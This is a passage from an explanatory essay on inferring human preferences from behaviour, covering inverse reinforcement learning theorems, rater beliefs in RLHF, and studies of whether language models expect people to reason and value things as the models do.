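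They then set a stricter standard, under which the observer must correctly rank every possible way of behaving, not just identify the best one. The Boltzmann-rational model meets this standard only if the mistake is about β. Suppose the smoker's real β is 2 and the observer assumes 1. She now smokes 94% of the time, and the observer infers a value of +2.8 when the felt value is +1.4. The observer doubles all of her values, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

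*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about β and also reports a more hopeful result. If a person acts as though they had a reward function close to their true one, for example because they are slightly mistaken about the task, the reward function the observer learns serves about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour would. This doesn't help with the smoker, because the smoker acts as though a cigarette were worth +1.4 when it is worth −1.

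Small mismatches can also produce large errors. Most of these models assume that people discount the future at a steady rate. With a discount of 0.9, for example, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an observer with nearly the right discount is not guaranteed to get nearly the right answer. In their 2023 paper, they had supposed that it would.

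Their explanation uses a journey that someone can make directly or by way of a stop. Suppose the stop is a café and the person's discount is 0.9. If we change any reward function by adding 900 to the reward for entering the café and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving one step later, the change is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 to her, so she acts exactly as before. An observer therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether she has the original reward function or the altered one. But an AI that plans with a discount of 0.89 values the same change at 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = +10. If going direct was better by less than 10, the AI will now send her to the café. A smaller mismatch in the discounts can do the same harm if the two changes to the rewards are larger.

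Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. However small the mismatch in the discount, they could not guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the score for two unrelated reward functions.

The same holds for mistakes about what actions lead to. Suppose that when someone on a slippery floor tries to step right, she is equally likely to go straight right, slide diagonally up and right, or slide diagonally down and right. One reward function gives her 3 for going straight right and nothing for either diagonal. Another gives her −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 per attempt, so she would behave identically under either. On a dry floor, she would step right under the first but not the second. An observer that does not know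 the floor is slippery could easily learn the wrong reward function.

These are worst cases, since few people feel a rush of 900 on entering a café and a loss of 1,000 on leaving. Skalse and Abate say that excluding such reward functions in advance may avoid some of their results, provided the true one isn't excluded. Their theorems rule out a guarantee, which matters for an AI that makes decisions nobody checks, but they don't establish how large the error would usually be. Chan and colleagues measured average performance and found that an approximate model of the bias often worked well enough.

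Studies of behaviour suggest that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic than exponential, meaning that people are very impatient about the immediate future and much less so about later delays. The smoker's single weight of 0.2 is a crude version of this. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that such people's behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the best policy for them. The evening decisions avoided this problem because they let the observer see choices about the same cigarette at two distances in time, but an AI can't count on seeing both.

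### What raters believe about the AI

Developers also ask people for their preferences directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers or actions, a program fits a reward function to their comparisons, and the AI learns to score well on it. The program usually relies on a version of the Boltzmann formula, in which the odds that a rater prefers the better item rise exponentially with how much better it is. The program also needs an assumption about what raters are judging. One common assumption is that they add up the rewards in what they were shown. Another is that they judge how good each move would be if the AI acted perfectly afterward.

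Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters judge each move by what they expect this particular AI to do next. In their example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge, which is better for a perfect driver, or by a longer road inland. A rater who chooses the inland road may only doubt that the car can stay on the cliff road, but a program that assumes raters expect perfect driving will infer that she doesn't mind long journeys. A rater with too much faith in the car may choose the cliff road, and the car may then learn to take a road it can't handle.

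To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, they showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, some a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and some no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Each pair showed the same route driven once quickly and once more cautiously. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash video chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

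When participants wrote about which skills the car still needed, those who had seen it crash also expressed more concern about its safety. This supports the explanation based on beliefs over the possibility that the crash video made people more nervous about driving in general. The analysis kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect among ordinary raters is uncertain.

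Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent that crossed a grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random. It learned from simulated raters who either knew how often it moved at random or expected it never to. Accurate beliefs helped most when the agent performed worst. When it moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 on average with the informed raters and −8.45 with the others. At 30%, the scores were −3.70 and −4.07. At 10%, however, the agent did better with the raters who overestimated it, scoring 3.11 against 1.47. The researchers suggest letting raters watch unselected examples of what the AI currently does before they make comparisons.

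### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The example stated that the cigarette was worth −1, so there was a right answer for the observer to find. A real observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot infer what someone wants from behaviour without assuming something about how that person chooses.

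"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always act the same way. For example, two people who each smoke 80% of the time may want different things, since one may want to smoke while the other wants to quit and keeps failing.

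| Person | What a cigarette is worth to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Biased smoker | −1 (+2 now, −3 later) | Gives later effects a weight of 0.2 and tends to pick what feels better |
| Unbiased smoker | +1.4 | Tends to pick the better option |
| Perverse chooser | −1.4 | Tends to pick the worse option |
| Biased and perverse chooser | +1 (−2 now, +3 later) | Gives later effects a weight of 0.2 and tends to pick what feels worse |
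| Indifferent smoker | 0 | Smokes 80% of the time, whatever it is worth |

An AI trying to help would keep cigarettes away from the first and third of these women and offer them to the second and fourth. It also has no safe option, because whatever it does, some reward function compatible with everything it has seen would give it at least half the maximum possible loss.

Watching her in more situations can eliminate particular explanations, but others will always fit. Her evening decisions rule out an unbiased smoker who values every cigarette at +1.4, because that woman would choose tomorrow's cigarette 80% of the time, not 45%. But they also fit a smoker who values a cigarette at +1.4 when the packet is in her hand and at −0.2 when she is planning ahead, or a perverse chooser with both signs reversed. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann allow, the observer knows what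 the person would do in every possible situation.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often use Occam's razor and choose the simplest. The idea that a woman always prefers the worse option seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found two problems.

The first is that the absurd theories are short. Every theory has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "She does this and wants nothing" and "she wants to do exactly what she does" are barely longer than that description. A realistic theory has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than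 for wine. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include thousands of such details. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic theory to be longer than the absurd ones, though they argue for this conjecture without proving it.

The second problem doesn't depend on that conjecture. Anyone who has the correct theory can reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it is given. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is identical. In the table, this turns the biased smoker into the biased and perverse chooser. The new theory is longer only by the few symbols needed for two minus signs, so preferring simpler theories can hardly help to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

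Looking inside a person's head might help, but it raises the same question. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants him to win, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he will. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half. That would suggest she wants money. But we would first have to know that this part of her brain represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled with what they represent.

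### What a normative assumption adds

To get an answer, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about which wants are likely or what counts as choosing well. Observation can't supply this claim, a problem they compare to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are can't by itself show how they ought to be.

One such assumption is that the smoker's evening decisions about tomorrow are a better guide to what she wants than the decisions she makes with a packet in her hand. The observer can then treat her evening choices as nearly free of bias, infer from them that she doesn't want the cigarette overall, and count the extra pull she feels in the moment as an error. Someone could instead argue that she really cares about her pleasure in the moment and that her evening resolutions are only guilt. Most people would probably prefer the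 first assumption, but the data are consistent with either. Stuart Armstrong later argued in *Normative assumptions need not be complex* that simple assumptions of this kind can narrow the possibilities to a reasonable reward function.

An AI that projects also makes a normative assumption, which is that people choose as it does. This lets it reach a definite answer when many answers fit the behaviour. Without any such assumption it couldn't reach one, so it needs a better assumption. The theorem shows that knowledge of how people choose has to come from somewhere other than their choices. Wants can still be inferred with that knowledge, as Chan and colleagues' observers did well when they were told how people chose.

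### How people manage, and whether an alien could

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong's 2020 post *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* explains this by proposing that humans have an "empathy module" for judging motives and rationality, which is much the same in everyone. A friend who watches the smoker light up and sigh uses the same module that the smoker uses on herself, so they both conclude that she wishes she could stop. In effect, people have a built-in normative assumption that they seldom notice because they share it.

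Armstrong argues that the module is a product of human evolution and not of pure logic, because it does badly when applied to things other than people, leading us to find motives in the weather, the stars and the stock market. Weakening it would reduce these mistakes but cause more mistakes about people. He concludes that if humans met aliens, each side would misjudge the other's motives, however much information they had.

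If no fact about the world settles what a person's motive is, it is unclear what misjudging it could mean. In a follow-up post, *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong answers that an error is a departure from the roughly universal way humans judge one another. By that standard, the observer who thinks the smoker values cigarettes at +1.4 is wrong because the smoker and nearly everyone who knew her would disagree.

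The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting under the username steve2152, replied that nobody needs a special module to learn what wanting is. People learn the word "doorknob" by encountering it in several situations and noticing what those have in common. He argued that an alien could likewise watch videos of humans, study ten clear examples labeled as human motivation, and form a concept close to ours, at least away from borderline cases. The alien would have to perceive and sort the world somewhat as we do, but it wouldn't need our desires or biases.

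Armstrong objected that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations we place on agents, and two very different interpretations can be equally valid. Byrnes answered with a story about a new factory worker whose colleague keeps saying that a machine is "flooping". The worker gradually learns that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt and a gear out of place, though none of these signs is always present. Byrnes argued that an alien could learn the general idea of wanting in the same way, from labeled examples of people who want to take a walk, braid their hair or be accepted. He did not think this contradicted the theorem, which is about fitting behaviour to a reward function and a planner.

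He seems to be right about that, because the labels serve as a normative assumption. An alien that learns from them doesn't have to guess whether the smoker is biased or perverse, since it has already seen how people describe such cases. This weakens Armstrong's claim that aliens would fail however much information they had, unless that information excludes human judgements. But it supports his view of where the answer comes from, because the people who wrote the labels had to interpret the behaviour first, and the alien learns their interpretation. Neither writer offers an experiment. The agreement Armstrong points to might also come partly from a shared upbringing and language rather than from shared machinery.

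Both arguments are also limited by how far people agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. One of Byrnes's ten examples would be that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. The smoker says in the evening that she wants to quit and the next day that she wants a cigarette, both times in a normal state of mind. An alien would need examples of people like her, and the labelers might not agree about them.

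A language model is better placed than the alien because human writing contains many explanations of what people want, including from smokers who want to quit. The model could learn from these how people judge such cases without sharing their biases, but only experiments can show whether it uses that knowledge when it infers what someone wants from their choices.

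## Do language models expect people to reason as they do?

In 2024, language models predicted that people would reason much as the models did, at least about gambles. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they usually picked the option with the higher expected value, and they greatly overestimated how often people do the same. Few later studies have tested this directly. Most record only a model's own choices, which can show that the model differs from people but not whether it would predict that people choose as it does.

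### Predicting which gamble people will take

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses 9,831 gambling problems from a large psychology dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. Its sample problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Both options are worth $5 on average, so expected value doesn't favour either. If the prize rose to $12, the gamble would be worth $6 on average, and a reasoner that went by expected value would always take it. Many people would still want the sure $5, because people tend to avoid risk when they have a good chance of winning and seek it with long shots, such as lottery tickets.

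The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. In separate tests, a model predicted which option a person would choose, predicted what percentage of people would choose each option, or made the choice itself. Claude 3 Opus did only the first because of the cost. The table gives GPT-4o's results when it used a chain of thought. A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

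| What GPT-4o did | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted one person's choice | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Predicted the percentage choosing each option | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Chose for itself | 0.93 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions of those choices followed expected value about as closely as its own choices did, as we would expect if it based its predictions on how it would choose. We might also see this if it treated any question about gambles as arithmetic, whoever was choosing.

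GPT-4o did predict people's choices better than expected value alone would have. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with those choices, compared with 0.48 for always predicting the option with the higher expected value. So when its predictions departed from expected value, they often did so where people's choices do.

Part of the gap could have come from the format, since a model that must name one option can't report that 60% of people would choose it. But when GPT-4o could give percentages, its correlation with expected value fell only to 0.85. The wording may also have mattered. The prompt described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which might lead a model to calculate averages. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because the prompts that asked for an immediate answer used the same words and got very different results.

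Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with expected value and 0.48 with people's choices. GPT-4 Turbo's correlations were higher, at 0.41 and 0.60. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's immediate predictions with 18 theories of how people choose. In the theory that fitted the predictions best, people are roughly rational most of the time but sometimes ignore the probabilities and treat every outcome as equally likely. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned step by step, its correlation with people's choices rose only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, while its correlation with expected value rose from 0.41 to 0.93.

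### Better predictions for monkeys

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o one of six descriptions of the person choosing, such as a woman aged 18–35 or a man aged 65–85. With a chain of thought, its predictions had correlations of 0.96–0.97 with expected value and 0.53–0.55 with people's actual choices. When they told it the chooser was a monkey, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87 and the correlation with people's actual choices rose to 0.63.

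With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's predictions for a monkey matched people's choices better than its predictions for people did. Random mistakes should have made the match worse, so the mistakes it predicted for the monkey must have resembled the ones people make. GPT-4o could apparently predict some of the ways people depart from expected value, but didn't fully do so when asked about people. When it answered immediately, its monkey predictions matched human choices slightly less well than its predictions for people did.

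### Inferring preferences from 47 choices

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on the reverse problem, working out what someone wants from what they choose. They adapted a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Suppose one person takes a bag holding a single black candy over a bag holding four candies of other colors, while another takes the only bag on offer, which holds a black candy and three others. The first choice is much better evidence that the person likes black candies. In another version, the items were electric shocks, so taking one shock rather than two revealed very little about which shock the person minded least.

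The language models compared the choices two at a time, and Liu and colleagues turned the results into a ranking. When GPT-4o used a chain of thought, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's for candies and 0.87 for shocks. GPT-4o's and people's rankings were both close to the ranking from a formal model that infers preferences from choices by assuming choosers are Boltzmann-rational. For candies, the correlation with that model was 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for people.

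So people interpret one another's choices as nearly rational, even though their own choices often aren't. An AI that does the same will seem to understand people well, because it draws the same inferences they do. But the experiment measured how well a model's inferences matched other people's, not whether they were right about what the choosers wanted. Choosing a bag of candy also involves little of the temptation that misled the smoker's observer, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o would misread the smoker.

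People may make a similar mistake when they predict others' choices between gambles. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be less affected by risk than they are themselves. A cautious person expects others to be cautious too, but less so. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices in their own dataset, so we don't know whether GPT-4o overestimated human rationality more than a person would have.

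### Guessing half the average

Researchers have also used a number-guessing game to study what models expect of others. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins. A player who thinks the others will pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 25. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way guesses 12.5, and one who takes another step guesses about 6. If everyone kept going, they would all arrive at 0, the game's equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own guess.

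Real players don't reason that far ahead. In a 1995 experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, students guessed 27 on average, so the best guess was about 13. A player who guessed 0 because they expected perfect reasoners would have been well below that. To win, a player has to judge how many steps of reasoning the others will take and then take one more.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models from 2024 the rules of 16 such games that people had already played. Some games used two-thirds of the average instead of half, and some used the median or the highest guess. Each model also got a description of its opponents and played each game 50 times. The table shows average guesses in four games with 18 players. The "best guess" column, calculated from the human averages, gives the number that would hit the target exactly if the other 17 players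 guessed the human average.

| Target and opponents | People | Best guess | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average, undergraduates | 27 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 42 |
| Two-thirds, undergraduates | 37 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 36 |
| Two-thirds, first-year economics students | 29 | 19 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 14 | 42 |
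| Two-thirds, game theory conference audience | 19 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 38 |

Apart from Llama, the models guessed well below people, by 10 to 17 points in the half-the-average game against undergraduates. Alekseenko and colleagues concluded that the models overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are. Their university's summary, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

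The results support this only in part. A good player should guess lower than people do on average, because the target is always a fraction of that average. In the half-the-average game, the four models came within about four points of the best guess. Against the first-year economics students, three of them guessed too high. The models most clearly overestimated their opponents when playing against the conference audience, where all four guessed at least five points too low. The study also compared average guesses rather than counting wins. Gemini's guesses in the half-the-average game averaged 13, but they varied so widely that many must have been far from the target.

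The models, again apart from Llama, also changed their guesses based on how their opponents were described. Some descriptions mentioned scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. When the target was two-thirds of the average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed 7 on average against high scorers and 42 against low scorers. In another game, it guessed 47 against angry opponents and 19 against opponents in a neutral mood. A model that assumed everyone reasons as it does would not have made these adjustments.

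But the prompt also told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. In one answer, Claude described itself as someone with a low test score who goes with their first instinct. It may have guessed high because it was playing a weak reasoner rather than because it expected weak opponents. And because the prompt told the models to assume that their opponents were like them, the game is a poor test of whether they would assume this unprompted.

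The models did make one mistake that had nothing to do with their opponents. With two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 50, for example, the target is about 23. So a guess of 0 can't lose, whatever the other player guesses. Yet none of the models guessed close to 0 on average, even against professionals. People often miss this too. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose 0.

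### When models reason less deeply than people

Other studies of the guessing game have found less sophisticated play. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, had models play one another and found that they took between zero and one step of reasoning, fewer than people had taken in earlier experiments. When the models played repeatedly, their guesses moved towards the equilibrium, as people's do.

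*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. In the two-thirds game, larger models mostly guessed lower, with two exceptions. A compressed version of the 3-billion model guessed about 1, and the largest model guessed 44 almost every time, whereas people average about 37. Each model also kept to one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread out.

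The study also varied the prompt, the randomness of the output, and whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. It measured the effects mainly in a game where four players decide over ten rounds how much to put into a shared pot. People usually start by giving about half of what they have and then give less each round. Models trained to follow instructions gave more in the first round than models without that training, and describing the game as cooperative or competitive made little difference on average. More randomness made the models' choices more varied, but no combination of settings reproduced people's decline in giving. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed depth of reasoning for a type of game and don't work out what the other players are doing as the game goes on.

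Both studies are evidence against a general rule that language models reason more deeply than people. They provide less evidence about projection, because a guess depends on both a forecast of the other players' guesses and a calculation of how to beat them. A model that guesses 44 may have forecast high guesses from the others, or it may have miscalculated its own. Asking it to forecast the average before choosing its own number would help to separate these explanations.

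### Digital twins with too few biases

A digital twin is a language model given detailed data about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. Because it has to predict someone else's answers, its mistakes are better evidence of what the model expects of people than the choices the model makes for itself. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used data on 2,058 Americans who had shown sixteen biases as a group in a set of classic experiments. They tested how many of those biases also appeared among the digital twins.

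| Model behind the twins | Biases reproduced, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11 |

One experiment tested how people guess when one outcome is more likely than another. If a light is red 70% of the time and green 30%, the best strategy is to guess red every time, but many people sometimes guess green. Only 30% of the human participants chose the best strategy, while the twins from every model did. In another experiment, people decided whether to accept a vaccine that carried a risk of its own. About 45% of people typically refuse, apparently because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. For the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused.

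Some human biases may be missing from the twins because of the model's knowledge rather than its reasoning. People who hear an arbitrary number before estimating how many countries there are in Africa tend to guess close to it. The twins mostly gave the correct answer, 54, whichever number came first, and Qwen's twins did so in 99.95% of cases. These answers use a fact that the model has learned but the person probably doesn't know. That error is closer to the curse of knowledge than to a belief that people are rational.

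The twins did show some bias, and were more likely to reproduce errors that depend on how well a description fits a stereotype. In the best-known example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Zhang and Ma liken the twins to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks, but the comparison fits some of the experiments much better than others. They also compared the twins' answers only with people's, and to test for projection they would have needed the models' own answers to the same questions.

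### What newer models choose, and what they predict

Nobody appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' prediction test on the models of 2026, but several studies have looked at what newer models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and compared their choices with those of a chooser that always maximises the expected payoff. The correlation was 0.86 to 1 for models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For people it was 0.14, which Ge and colleagues think is so low because they picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between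 the two kinds of model.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-5.2, which took a gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure option and 3% of the time when it was worth less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. When the options were worth the same on average, as in the choice between a sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10, both models usually chose the sure option, with GPT-5.2 taking the gamble 28% of the time and Claude 32%.

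Neither study tested the models' predictions of other people's choices. If these models project, their predictions about gambles should be badly wrong, because their own choices are so unlike people's. But a model can maximise expected value and still correctly predict that most people don't.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict people's behavior. It used records of people playing economic games and answering personality questionnaires. In one task, a model saw a player's earlier moves and predicted the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5, was off by an average of about 18 points on a 100-point scale. General-purpose models also predicted that people would be more alike than they were. Across nine tasks, Claude Opus 5's predictions varied about half as much as people's real answers, and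 Gemini 3.1 Pro's about 70% as much. Predictions from Centaur, a model with extra training on psychology experiments, varied 93% as much.

A model would also predict that people are more alike than they are if it used itself as the template for everyone, or if it had learned what the average person does and always predicted that. The scores don't show whether the errors leaned towards rational choice, so they neither confirm nor contradict Liu and colleagues' result.

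Huang and colleagues separately had the models play the two-thirds guessing game against recorded human players. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions, and one version of GPT-5.6 won 10%. Whether these are good results depends on how many people were in each session, since each of ten equally skilled players would win about 10% of the time. Models did worse than people in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields and have to anticipate how others will divide theirs. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that many of the models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped than people's. A model may lose such games because it expects too much of its opponents or because it plays badly.

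*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) provides the best evidence that a recent model can judge how deeply others reason. GPT-5, DeepSeek and human participants played against programs that reasoned at different depths. People and DeepSeek did worse as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 also tracked its opponent's sophistication more accurately than people did, so it didn't treat every opponent as equally rational. But it could learn about each program from a series of moves. Liu and colleagues' models had to predict a stranger's choice without seeing any of that person's other choices, and an assistant with a new user is often in the same position.

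## Do language models expect people to share their values and tastes?

Language models sometimes predict that people are more generous and trusting than they are. This may be projection, because many models choose generously themselves. But few experiments have compared a model's own values with its predictions about people, and the closest ones give mixed results.

### False consensus in language models

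Choi, Hong and Kim (2025), in *People will agree what I think*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B for the false consensus effect, using Ross and colleagues' four stories from 1977. One is the story about the supermarket release, and another is about whether to contest a speeding ticket that contains mistakes. Each model played 40 students, split equally between Koreans and European Americans and between men and women.

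The original experiment compared people who had chosen differently, but the models' choices hardly varied. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, the model made the same choice for all 40 students. Choi and colleagues therefore told the model which option the student had chosen, testing both options, and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table shows the model's estimate for the first option when the student had chosen it, minus its estimate for that same option when the student had chosen the other one, in percentage points.

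| Model | Term paper: work alone or in a team | Supermarket: sign or refuse | Speeding ticket: pay or contest | Space programme: vote for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |

The gap was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 cases. It averaged about 11 points, compared with 17 points for the students in 1977.

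This is weak evidence of projection, because the student in the prompt made the choice, not the model. The 11-point gap also isn't necessarily a mistake, since a reasoner who knew only one student's choice could justify a gap of 33 points.

A rough check is to compare the models' own choices with their predictions about other people. In the speeding ticket story, GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral chose to contest the ticket for every student, yet they estimated that 57–70% of people would pay it. They therefore expected most people to choose differently from them. Choi and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models less likely to predict that people would challenge a legal penalty.

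When Choi and colleagues added an argument against the student's choice to the supermarket story, the effect reversed in all four models. Claude's gap went from 25.5 points to −29.5, so it predicted that more people would sign when the student had refused and the prompt included an argument for signing. The estimates seem to have followed whichever option the added argument supported, and a model with firm tastes of its own should be harder to sway.

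Asking for reasoning before the estimate often narrowed the gap. In the supermarket story, Claude's gap fell to about 7 points and Mixtral's fell from 41 to 15. But in the space story, Claude's rose from 9 to 16. When GPT-4 was then told to reconsider its reasoning, its gap in the supermarket story rose from 8 points to 25. Reasoning at length therefore doesn't reliably narrow the gap, and with gambles it had brought models' predictions closer to expected value than people's choices are. Newer models have since replaced all four.

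### People and their digital twins

In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the models had almost no information about the people whose choices they estimated, but a digital twin has far more. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 1,784 Americans by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then put new questions to the people and their twins in 19 preregistered studies, whose plans they had published in advance. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

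Most of the results come from GPT-4.1. The researchers compared the twins with versions of the same model that were given less information about the person. They calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale. For example, if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures how well the model predicted which people would give higher or lower answers than others.

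| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person made it slightly better at ranking people but barely improved its guesses at what each person would say. These simulated twins did no better overall when built on GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero.

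A low correlation doesn't show that the language model was projecting, because the answers were hard to predict by any method. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data. Unlike the twins, it could learn from up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, but its correlation was still below 0.29.

The direction of the twins' mistakes is more useful evidence. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality.

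Insufficient individuation means that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave when it knew nothing about the person (0.175 away on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's real answers (0.252 away).

We should expect a somewhat narrow spread even from a good forecaster, because when the evidence about someone is weak, the best guess is close to the average. If predictions can only reach a correlation of 0.29 with people's answers, the most accurate ones will be spread about 29% as widely as the answers themselves. A narrow spread is a more serious fault in a twin meant to stand in for a real person, since a group of such twins would disagree much less than a group of people.

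The twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closest, at 0.132, to those the model gave when it knew only the person's demographics. The twins also showed representation bias, as they were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

The ideological biases look most like projected values. Compared with the people they represented, the twins gave answers that were:

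- more trusting, with more agreement that people are fair
- more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone
- more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges
- more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by targeted advertising

The twins also rated creative ideas lower because they came from humans. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, describes a related "blue-shift", in which richer descriptions of people make simulated answers more progressive. If that holds generally, giving a model more detail about someone could worsen this bias.

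Hyper-rationality covers both knowledge and reasoning. The twins were more likely than people to choose what they watched online in order to influence later recommendations. They also didn't show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. The default option didn't sway them in a newly designed experiment, but it had a strong effect in a famous published one. The published experiment was probably described in the model's training data, so the model could reproduce the human bias there without reproducing it in a new experiment.

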